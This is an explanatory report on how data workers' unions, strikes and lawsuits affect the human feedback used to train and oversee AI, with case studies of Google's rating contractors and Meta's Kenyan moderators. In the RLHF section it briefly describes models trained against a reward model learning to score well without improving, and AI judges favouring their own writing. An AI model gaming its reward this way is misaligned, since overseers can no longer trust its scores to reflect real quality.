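# Collective bargaining by data workers and its effect on the human oversight of AI

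## Who data workers are, what human feedback does and how bargaining works

Data workers earn money by labelling, rating, writing, testing or moderating the material that AI systems learn from. Most work for outsourcing firms or through online platforms, and AI and social media companies buy the results. Since 2023, data workers in the United States, Kenya, Ireland, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom have formed unions, gone on strike or sued. The companies that buy the work have often responded by ending contracts or automating the tasks.

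Data work goes by several names. An annotator labels text, images, audio or video, or writes examples for training. A rater scores or compares the outputs of a search engine or AI model. A content moderator decides whether posts break a platform's rules, and those decisions can also train automated filters.

These disputes can affect how well people oversee AI, because companies use the workers' judgements to train and test models and to check the automated systems that now do some of the testing. Collective bargaining, in which workers negotiate with an employer as a group, could change the cost and quality of those judgements, whether they arrive on time and how freely the workers can give them.

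### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The best-known use of these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. A company trains a model to follow instructions, trains a second model to predict human preferences, and uses the second to improve the first.

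Suppose a user asks whether a phone charger with a frayed cable is safe to use, and the model writes two answers. A rater reads both, along with guidelines that might, for example, put accuracy above friendliness. The rater thinks answer B is somewhat better and marks this on a scale, often of five or eight points, that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Because the rater only compares the two answers, B can get the higher rating even if both are wrong.

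Most of what the rater thought disappears at the next step. Even projects that collected eight-point ratings reduced each one to a binary signal: B over A. Many such pairs then train a reward model, which is usually a language model that developers have adapted to give any answer a single score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

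P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, B has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to about 73% if B leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices.

From then on, the reward model stands in for the rater. The AI writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. One person's choice about a charger therefore has a tiny influence on answers to questions that person never saw, and a mistake in the guidelines spreads in the same way. The reward model only approximates what people want, and an AI trained too hard against it learns to score well without getting better, so developers limit how much this training can change the AI. Some newer methods skip the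 reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they still need someone or something to choose between answers.

The comparisons are also hard to stockpile, because they work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The useful gains should come towards the end.

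### Where people remained in 2026

By 2026, AI models had taken over most of the writing in this process and much of the scoring. People still did some of the comparing, testing and checking, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

Early chatbots learned the question-and-answer format from examples that people wrote by hand. According to Lambert, stronger models now write better examples than most human writers can produce in large numbers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still write prompts and devise difficult tasks.

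Much of the training in mathematics and programming doesn't require people to judge the model's answers. A program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name dates from late 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken up a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models.

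Many useful answers have no such check. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An automated rater, an AI model that takes the place of a human rater, scores the answer against the rubric. A model can also write the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question from a reference answer, which avoided the cost of human annotation. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) compared rubrics that a model generated for itself with rubrics written by physicians and found similar results on two of three models. That comparison still needed the physicians' rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, includes recent work that trains on criteria written by experts.

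It is harder to tell whether AI can replace people at preference comparisons, the task in the charger example. Academic studies find that AI preferences train a model about as well as human ones, and they cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human comparison. Yet the leading companies treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but has biases that carry over systematically into the model. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI feedback they used to train the latest models.

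In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports its pre-release tests, Anthropic confirmed that workers from data work platforms still help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

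Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a model with hostile prompts to test its safeguards. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it among the ordinary tasks of data workers. Companies also bring in specialists for the most dangerous subjects. For example, Anthropic had biologists and chemical defence experts test Mythos 5.1, alongside automated tests.

Evaluation before release is divided between people and AI in a similar way. AI judges do much of the scoring because they are cheap and fast, while people write the benchmarks and decide which answers are correct. The judges also need checking, since they can be inconsistent and tend to rate their own writing higher. In some of the research that Lambert reviews, sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI worked best.

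Content moderation contributes more directly to automation. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) describes how human labels train the classifiers that filter harmful posts, and how platforms then use those classifiers to replace some or all of the human review. The classifiers perform poorly on new slang, posts that mix languages, and coded spellings that users invent to evade them. Updating them requires new labels from people who understand the language.

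### Clients, contractors and platforms

AI companies rarely employ the people whose judgements train their models. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediary firms. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public information, so the real numbers are probably higher.

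Some AI companies used to hire data workers more directly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Anthropic recruited mainly American workers for its 2022 research, first on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later on the freelance site Upwork. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, it had several data work platforms recruit and manage workers.

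The client is the AI or platform company that buys the work. A contractor is an outsourcing firm that employs data workers, often in an office, and sells what they produce. It may pass part of a job to a subcontractor. A labelling platform offers tasks online to people it treats as self-employed. Control over the work usually divides roughly as follows, although contracts differ.

| Layer | Pay | Guidelines | Speed | Access to work |
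|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Sets the price of the contract, which limits wages | Writes or approves them | Sets volumes and deadlines | Starts, moves or ends projects |
| Contractor | Sets wages and bonuses | Trains staff in them and checks compliance | Turns deadlines into individual targets | Hires, assigns and dismisses |
| Subcontractor | Pays wages from its share of the contractor's fee | Receives them at second hand | Passes targets on | Recruits staff and holds their contracts |
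| Platform | Sets a rate per task | Displays them, sometimes with a test | Tracks output | Opens and closes accounts, allocates tasks |

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, drew on consultations with workers, organisers and researchers. African participants described so many layers of subcontracting that workers did not know who was responsible for wages or grievances. The study also describes accuracy targets of 98 to 99% and software that logs the average time a worker spends on each item. For some workers, bonuses that depend on such targets made up 50 to 70% of total pay.

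*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* points out that outsourcing lets AI companies avoid managing these workers or setting their wages, but the companies still have a good deal of influence. Silva found single clients that accounted for 14 to 48% of an intermediary's revenue, while the clients spread their work over several suppliers. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, a large labelling company. Google, which had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's income, quickly cut ties, and other clients followed. A month later Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 contract workers, none of whom had any say in the deal.

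### How many data workers there are, and where

No reliable count of data workers exists. In the most widely circulated estimate, Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) at the World Bank put the number of people who do online gig work at between 154 million and 435 million. Du and Okolo mistakenly give roughly this range as the number of "data laborers". The estimate covers freelancing of every kind as well as small online tasks, as the sociologist Casilli (2023) noted in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers*. The two ends of the range also differ in what they count. The lower figure leaves out China, while the upper one includes people who do gig work for less than ten hours a week, according to the slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*.

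For the United States alone, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimated that the industry provided nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" and 9,000 full-time jobs in 2024. Scale AI commissioned the study and has an interest in a high estimate. The number of individual workers is also unclear because one person can work on several platforms, although *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (Combs, 2025) quotes a passage from the report that refers to "nearly 200,000 people". The American workforce is probably in the low hundreds of thousands, most of it part-time, and the global workforce is probably several times larger, though the exact multiple is unknown.

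GIZ names India, the Philippines and Kenya as the main centres of the lower-paid work. It also lists hubs elsewhere in South and Southeast Asia, in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, and in Venezuela and Argentina. Most data workers are between 20 and 35, and many have degrees. The firms that hire them tend to be based elsewhere. In Silva's study, 20 of the 30 intermediaries have their headquarters in the United States. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 moderation and annotation firms that use African workers. Of these, 11 also ran centres on other continents, and some had no African office.

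Pay for data work varies by country. Contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour on tasks that supported ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned under $2 for similar work for the same company, according to GIZ. A union in one country therefore bargains knowing that the client may already have a cheaper supplier in another.

### How collective bargaining works

An employer can easily replace an individual rater who asks for more money. In collective bargaining, workers negotiate together, usually through a union, to make themselves harder to replace. The union first needs recognition, which means that the employer agrees to bargain with it or a public authority orders the employer to do so. American employees usually gain recognition by winning an election run by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board. The employer must then bargain in good faith, though it need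 not agree to anything. In the United Kingdom, the Central Arbitration Committee can order recognition. Irish law leaves the decision to the employer.

If the talks succeed, the two sides sign a collective agreement, a contract that sets terms such as wages, hours, redundancy pay or breaks after work on disturbing material. If the talks fail, the workers may strike, refusing together to work until the employer makes concessions. A strike puts the most pressure on an employer that needs the work soon and cannot get it elsewhere. German employees can also elect a works council, a body with legal rights to information and consultation. It is separate from the union and cannot call a strike.

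Labour law mostly reserves collective bargaining rights for employees, which leaves out many people who work through platforms. Others have these rights but struggle to use them. Non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from sharing information with each other. Fairwork, a research project, had assessed four of the suppliers in Silva's study, and only one of them protected freedom of association. Yang, a researcher in Melbourne, described a newer obstacle in an August 2026 commentary: some workers cannot tell whether they answer to a human manager or an AI agent, which weakens their right to bargain.

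A collective agreement generally binds only the parties to it. Suppose a client pays a contractor $20 for an hour of rating, of which the rater receives $12, and a union wins a rise to $15. The contractor has to take the extra $3 from its own margin or ask the client to pay more. The client is not a party to the agreement, so it can refuse, and when its contract with the contractor ends it can send the work to a cheaper firm without breaking any promise to the raters. The agreement also does not cover whatever the contractor does not control, which often includes the guidelines and the deadlines.

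The law makes an exception when a client controls a contractor's staff closely enough to count as their joint employer. The client must then bargain with them or answer for their treatment. When data workers went to court, Google and Meta both denied responsibility as employers and pointed to their suppliers instead. A client can also choose to impose labour standards on its suppliers. Anthropic wrote that its procurement contracts set out wellness standards for crowd workers and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay. But the workers are not parties to those contracts and generally cannot enforce them.

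### Cost, continuity, quality and independence

Bargaining could affect human feedback in four ways, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others. One is cost, meaning what the client pays for each usable judgement, including management, checking and discarded batches. A higher wage can leave this cost almost unchanged if it reduces waste. How far a higher wage would lead clients to switch to automated raters is a separate economic question.

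Continuity means that feedback arrives when a training run or a safety test needs it, from people who already know the guidelines. Strikes, resignations, mass redundancies and a client's decision to change supplier all interrupt it. In the six-week contract that Lambert describes, a stoppage in the fifth week would harm the buyer far more than one in the first.

Quality is how accurately and consistently the judgements capture what they are supposed to measure. Researchers can test it by comparing raters' judgements with one another, with the guidelines or with an expert's answer. These tests can give different results, since raters who all follow a bad guideline can agree with one another and still differ from the expert. People also disagree about what a rater's judgement should represent.

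Independence is a rater's freedom to record an honest judgement, challenge a guideline or report a problem outside the company without losing work over it. A rater can be accurate, punctual and inexpensive without having this freedom. A union might protect a worker who speaks up, but a contractor that depends on one client for half its revenue has a strong reason to want that worker to stay quiet.

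## Google's raters in the United States

Appen, an Australian data company, earned about a third of its revenue from Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. In 2022 Appen's American raters began a public campaign for better pay. They organised through the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), which is named after Google's parent company and admits employees of both Google and its contractors.

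The union later fought similar disputes at three more contractors, Accenture, Cognizant and GlobalLogic. The Accenture and Cognizant staff were mostly writers, designers and data specialists rather than raters, but their cases led to rulings on whether Google has to bargain with its contractors' employees.

### A pay rise at Appen without recognition

The raters worked for RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary whose only known client was Google. They judged search results and advertisements for roughly $10 to $13 an hour, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. A limit of 29 hours a week kept them from qualifying for health care and sick leave, according to KQED. In 2019 Google announced minimum standards for contractors' staff, including $15 an hour, but these raters did not receive them.

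In May 2022 union members petitioned Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible for Google Search, and in October they met RaterLabs managers. According to CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*, an announcement from AWU's parent union, the first result came on 28 December, when Appen said that from 1 January 2023 the raters would earn $14 or $14.50 an hour, depending on length of service. The union estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people benefited and that the raise was worth about $10 million in total.

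After rallies on both coasts in February, the raters learned that their pay would rise again, to $15 by the end of 2023. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, noted that the union had no collective bargaining rights. It had won two rises through petitions and publicity, but the raters had no collective agreement to enforce if Appen reversed its decision. The first rise was also less generous than it looked, since one rater was already earning $14.50 in 2012, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s search quality raters protest for higher pay*.

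### The warning about Bard

From January 2023, the raters also received tasks for Bard, the chatbot that Google later replaced with Gemini. In May, Ed Stackhouse, who had been a Google rater for about ten years, wrote to Congress in connection with a Senate hearing on AI. He warned that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

That September, Stackhouse said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. If they went over the limit, an automated system could lock their accounts, and they might wait days or weeks for paid work. They could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get their accounts locked. Stackhouse was still earning $14.50 an hour.

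*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) described documents that gave raters deadlines as short as three minutes. Raters scored helpfulness against six-point guidelines that covered qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to look for misleading content, using only what they already knew or could find in a quick web search, and were not required to do a rigorous fact check. In an example answer about who Michael Jackson was, the guidelines treated dating his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988 as a minor error.

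That rule is reasonable for a film date, but another example in the same instructions was the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where a plausible answer that nobody has checked could hurt someone. The raters were not required to have expertise in medicine or law, and they could contact Google only through a comment box on each task.

Google replied that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been scoring tone or presentation instead. It said the ratings did not directly affect the model's output and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed that an AI system flagged raters for being slow, and said Appen handled all performance reviews. The documents support Stackhouse's account of the short deadlines and light checking. They can't show how many wrong answers got through as a result, and neither Google nor the union published a test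 of that. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later survey of American data workers by Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, also has a section on time pressure.

On 31 May 2023 Appen dismissed six raters, including Stackhouse and a colleague, Michelle Curtis, who had spoken for the union on pay. The company cited "business conditions", although it had recently offered them bonuses for working longer hours. On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise and runs union elections. The charges named Google and Appen as joint employers, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). The union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that Appen gave all six their jobs back, with back pay, nine days after the filing.

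The raters had criticised a client's product in public and kept their jobs, an independence that data workers usually lack. But Appen backed down before the Board ruled, so the case set no precedent for other raters.

### Google leaves Appen

The jobs lasted another nine months. On 20 January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen told investors in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had no prior knowledge of the decision. The work had brought in $82.8 million in 2023. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), at least 2,000 people in the United States and Canada stood to lose their work without severance pay.

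Google said it ended Appen's contract to make its supplier operations more efficient. No public evidence shows that the union influenced the decision. The contract was global, while the union's campaign was North American, and cancelling all of it would have been an excessively broad way to get rid of a few thousand American raters.

Higher wages may still have made Appen a less attractive supplier. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) puts the gross margin on the Google work at 26%, or about $21.5 million after payments to crowd workers. If the union's $10 million is an annual figure and Appen paid all of it, the first rise took nearly a third of what it would otherwise have kept. Appen would then have had little room to cut its price. But Google may have covered part of the cost, since Appen spoke to Google before announcing the rise.

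Google still needed raters after it gave Appen notice that it was ending their contract. Around this time, Google said it worked with about 16,000 outside search raters, according to MediaPost's *Google Cancels Contract With Search Quality Rating And AI Data Company*. New advertisements for such jobs appeared by 26 January, six days after the notice, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024).

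### When a client counts as an employer

AWU could have avoided much of this problem if the law had treated Google as an employer too. The Board's joint-employer rule, which dates from 2020, works roughly like this:

1. The union identifies the group of workers it wants to represent and names both companies as their employers.
2. The Board looks at the essential terms of those workers' jobs: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction.
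3. It asks whether the client actually controls at least one of these terms, and whether that control is direct, immediate and substantial. A client that agrees a low price with its contractor puts pressure on wages, but only indirectly.
4. If the client passes this test, it is a joint employer and must bargain alongside the contractor.

The union first won under this rule with a Cognizant team in Austin, Texas, that maintained data quality for Google's YouTube Music. The union petitioned the Board in October 2022. A regional director found in March 2023 that Google and Cognizant were joint employers, and in April the workers voted 41 to 0 for the union. In July the Board agreed that Google had enough control over supervision, benefits and hours to be a joint employer.

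Google and Cognizant refused to bargain, partly because American employers cannot appeal directly against a union's certification. They have to refuse to bargain, wait for the National Labor Relations Board to find a violation, and then challenge that finding in court. The delay costs them little because, under a precedent from 1970, the Board does not make employers pay workers what they might have gained by bargaining.

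In January 2024, the Board ordered Google and Cognizant to bargain. The contract between the two companies, which Google had extended every year until then, expired in February, and the team's project ended with it. Cognizant moved some of the work overseas. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company did not choose or change contracts based on whether a supplier's workers had a union.

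In April 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Board's order. Henderson (2025), in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, wrote for three judges that the case was moot because Google and Cognizant no longer had a relationship in Austin that could make them joint employers. The judge called the timing of the contract's end "troubling", since the yearly renewal had come due around the time of the regional director's ruling. However, the companies did renew the contract that year, for the last time. It then expired on its own terms, and no party, including Google, had asked the court to declare the case moot.

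The court did not decide whether the Board was right about Google's control. It left the Board free to revisit the question in other complaints about the same workers, including claims of retaliatory firings. It also observed that Google and Cognizant could write future contracts to avoid joint-employer status. Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, concluded that such a dispute can disappear once the contractual relationship ends.

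### A contract with Accenture, but not with Google

The Accenture dispute has lasted longer because part of the team remained. Its members wrote and designed Google's help pages, and some also worked on the quality of answers in Google Search and the company's chatbot. In July 2023, while they were organising, Accenture announced that it would cut the American team from about 130 people to 40. *'Incredibly suspicious'* (Alba and Eidelson, 2023) reports that workers were told to train their replacements in India and the Philippines. Accenture said it had decided on the cuts before it was notified of possible union activity, and Google said they were meant to save money and improve efficiency.

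Tahlia Kirk, who trained writers on the team, predicted "irrevocable damage" to content quality as experienced staff left. Kirk supported the union and made the prediction before the handover, and neither company released figures that would test it. Still, this is a clear case of a client, rather than a strike, causing a loss of continuity.

Those who remained voted 26 to 2 for the union in a count that November. A year later the Board voted two to one to uphold the finding that Google was their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024). Google again refused to bargain, but Accenture negotiated. In December 2024 about 25 workers ratified AWU's first collective agreement. It guaranteed remote work, banned Accenture from monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements, and created a committee through which managers must consider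 workers' views on software tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024). The agreement runs for two years and provides six weeks of severance pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Help Content Creation Team*.

On 8 April 2026 the Board ordered Google to bargain as well. Google had argued that its situation had changed in July 2024, when it stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture's staff. The Board refused to reconsider. It noted that Google had not raised the change before the November 2024 ruling, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers.

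Google's argument shows that the law gives a client that wants to avoid bargaining a reason to promise its contractors' staff nothing. Appen's raters had spent two years asking Google to enforce its $15 minimum. In the Accenture case, the same kind of standard helped to show that Google controlled the workers' terms and therefore had to bargain with them.

Google appealed, and the union filed its own challenge to the Board's decision. A lottery assigned the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit on 23 April, and the court had apparently not decided it by early December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) called the assignment a blow to Google because that court has largely sided with the Board.

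The rule itself may not last either. In May 2025, the Service Employees International Union asked the appeals court in Washington to review it (Iafolla, 2025). The International Franchise Association (2026) and other business groups want the court to reject that challenge.

### GlobalLogic and the ban on talking about pay

While Google was winding down its work with Appen, it had already begun using GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, for more skilled rating. GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", many of them teachers or people with advanced degrees, who graded and rewrote chatbot answers and drafted instructions for training. The group grew to about 1,800 by January 2025 and had shrunk to about 1,400 by May, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). An AWU organiser estimated that Google might use as many as 12,000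 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

GlobalLogic had hired so fast that it turned to staffing agencies, whose workers could earn much less than direct hires for the same work. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* reported that Ricardo Levario, one of the original 25, said direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour and agency workers $18 to $22. These figures come from one organiser, but they fit Fraizer's finding that agency workers received about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took a cut. General raters, who did not need the same qualifications, started at $16 an hour.

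On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. The staff worked remotely, so the ban removed their easiest way to meet one another. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged them to keep chatting about films, food and pets but said that money, days off and benefits were not really appropriate topics to share with everyone.

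American law may allow an employer to restrict conversation at work, but an employer that permits talk about other personal subjects must also permit talk about working conditions. This protection covers employees even if they have no recognised union, as was the case at GlobalLogic.

Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi the day after the meeting and lost the job the following Monday, within hours of a reply from GlobalLogic's head of human resources. Fraizer said union membership then tripled, but did not give the starting number. GlobalLogic later dismissed Michael Bailey, a super rater who had recorded a disciplinary meeting and shared the audio with other members. A third worker lost their job after warning colleagues that they might lose the right to join a union because of new management duties.

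Some of the new restrictions also affected the work. GlobalLogic told content moderators not to ask one another too many questions, but still expected 97% accuracy. Moderators who can't discuss a difficult case have to guess how the guidelines apply, and they may guess differently. The rule made organising harder and could also have made the labels less consistent, although nobody has published accuracy figures from before and after it took effect.

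AWU took the case to the Board on 18 February. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union accused GlobalLogic of creating the policy in response to Levario and then using it as grounds for dismissal. Bailey also filed a complaint. At the time, the Board had too few members to decide cases because President Trump had just removed one.

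In April, GlobalLogic workers sent the company a letter calling for better pay parity and job security. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said, much as it had in the Appen case, that the workers were Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. It also said that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct.

### Job losses and the automated rater

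In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. Workers said the dismissals came without warning and saw them as part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). If all of these contractors were among the 1,400 raters Fraizer had counted in May, GlobalLogic cut about one in seven raters.

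Another explanation is that Google and GlobalLogic needed fewer people. WIRED saw internal documents that pointed to an attempt to automate the rating by training a system on the human raters' judgements. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, a summary of that reporting, says the raters feared they were training their own replacement.

The claim is plausible, since a company normally needs human ratings to train or check an automated rater. But the documents don't show how much of the work the system had taken over by August, or whether it caused the dismissals. Retaliation and automation can also go together, because a manager who expects to need fewer raters next year has less to lose by firing the ones who complain.

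Former GlobalLogic workers had at least two complaints before the Board when the cuts came. By late 2026 the Board again had enough members to decide cases, but its Republican majority may reconsider several precedents, as OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* explained in December. No ruling or settlement in the GlobalLogic cases appears to have become public by then. The raters still had no recognised union, and even if they won every complaint, they would get reinstatement, back pay and a change of policy, but not a contract.

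### How long the gains lasted

With the raises that Appen's raters won, someone who went from $10 to $14 an hour in January 2023 and worked the maximum 29 hours a week would have earned about $7,300 more by the time the Google projects ended. If Appen introduced the later rise to $15 only at the end of 2023, as promised, raters received it for about eleven weeks. At Cognizant, the order to bargain came a month before the contract expired and never led to negotiations.

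Each time, the raters or their colleagues had pressured a contractor that could grant better terms but could not promise that the work would continue. A larger union would not have solved this by itself, because even a unanimous vote in Austin gave the workers no control over Google's next purchasing decision. To keep what they won, they needed either an obligation on Google or a benefit that would keep some value after Google left.

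The Accenture agreement includes one such benefit, the six weeks of severance pay, which Appen's raters did not have. The two-year agreement dates from December 2024 and was due to expire around the end of 2026. Talks on a second contract were under way in April, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, and the union wanted Google to take part.

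## Meta's moderators and annotators in Nairobi

Kenyan courts have had to consider whether Meta, which owns Facebook, employed the staff of its contractor Sama, a San Francisco company with more than 3,000 staff in Kenya. Sama's content moderators reviewed Facebook posts until 2023, and its annotators labelled images and video for Meta's AI until 2026. Both kinds of work ended after workers described them to journalists, and both times some of the workers accused Meta of retaliation.

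### Moderating Facebook at Sama

Sama's moderators covered posts from eastern and southern Africa, and many came from abroad because of the languages they spoke. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a court ruling that sets out evidence from both sides, includes Mahlet Yilma Lemma's account. In 2019 Lemma answered an advertisement in Ethiopia for Amharic-speaking call centre agents. The offer letter gave the job title as content moderator, but Lemma said nobody explained what this meant until training began in Nairobi.

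Lemma had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and decide whether it broke Meta's rules. By this account, moderators had to average no more than 60 seconds per item and handled 500 to 1,000 items a day. Sama denied that it pressed anyone to finish within 60 seconds or judged performance by speed, and it called the totals impossible. At a minute each, 500 items would take a little over eight hours and 1,000 nearly 17, so the higher figure is realistic only if most items took much less time. A moderator who watched only the first and last 15 seconds could also miss anything in the middle of a longer video.

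Another moderator, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, reviewed footage of killings from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and reported chronic migraine and insomnia. A non-disclosure agreement prevented Gebrekidan from discussing the work even with family. Sama said it let moderators blur and mute disturbing material, offered counselling around the clock and provided insurance that covered mental health treatment. It denied that the job had caused the moderators' illnesses.

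The moderators later filed psychiatric diagnoses in court. Of 144 who had a clinical assessment, 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. At least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. These numbers come from the moderators' side of the case, which people with symptoms may have been more likely to join, so the numbers may not represent everyone who did the job.

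### Daniel Motaung's lawsuit

Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to a TIME magazine report republished in part by the research site MediaWell. In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking, union busting, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. Sama replied that the dismissal was lawful.

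Meta mainly argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. The two Meta companies in the case were American and Irish, and they said they did not trade in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers pointed out that Meta sold advertising to reach Kenyan users. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case. Nothias, a researcher at New York University who has followed the lawsuits, says lawyers for both companies had asked the court to stop Motaung from speaking to the press.

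### The end of moderation at Sama

On 10 January 2023 Sama told its moderators that it would stop moderating content. About 260 people were due to lose their jobs, on a date eventually set as 31 March. Two weeks before then, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm taking over the work. More than 180 moderators eventually joined the case. According to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024), they said they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel then blacklisted them.

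The 2023 ruling records these positions:

| Issue | The moderators | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Meta controlled the work, the standards and the pay | Sama accepted that it was the employer; Meta pointed to the written contracts with Sama |
| Reason for the redundancies | Retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit; Meta still needed moderators | Sama had chosen to concentrate on annotation for AI |
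| Consultation | Sama did not consult them, and its first notices were really dismissals | Sama held four meetings and collected written feedback |
| Hiring at Majorel | Majorel rejected them because they had worked at Sama | Majorel could set its own criteria; Meta played no part in a supplier's recruitment |

Sama said it had delayed the last working day to 31 March because Meta wanted time for the new supplier to set up. The companies' own evidence therefore supports the moderators on one point, that Meta still needed the work even if Sama no longer wanted to do it.

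That doesn't prove that Meta ordered the dismissals. Motaung's complaint could have led to them without any instruction from Meta, because Sama had its own reasons to stop moderating content. Moderation employed fewer than one in ten of Sama's Kenyan staff, and it had brought the company a lawsuit and a good deal of bad publicity. Sama later said it regretted taking on the work.

The claim about Majorel is harder to dismiss. The moderators already knew Facebook's policies and spoke the right languages, while Sama's recruits had needed about a month of training. Yet Majorel did not interview or hire any of those who applied, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks corporate abuses. Some said they received messages giving their time at Sama as the reason. Majorel replied that it had already recruited and begun training other people. How suspicious this looks depends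 partly on how many moderators applied.

### Why a judge called Meta the principal employer

On 2 June 2023 Byram Ongaya, a judge of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, found that the two Meta companies were the moderators' "principal employers". Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supported the case, used the phrase "true employer", which became the usual description. The Court of Appeal later quoted the reasoning in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). It went roughly like this:

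1. Meta owned the work, which consisted of reviewing posts on its platforms.
2. The moderators did it in a digital workspace that Meta supplied, under policies that Meta imposed.
3. Meta supervised them with digital tools, used the measurements to calculate their pay and provided the money.
4. Sama recruited and trained them, gave them an office and acted as a personnel department.
5. The companies had not produced an outsourcing contract that divided an employer's duties between them, so nothing relieved Meta of those duties.

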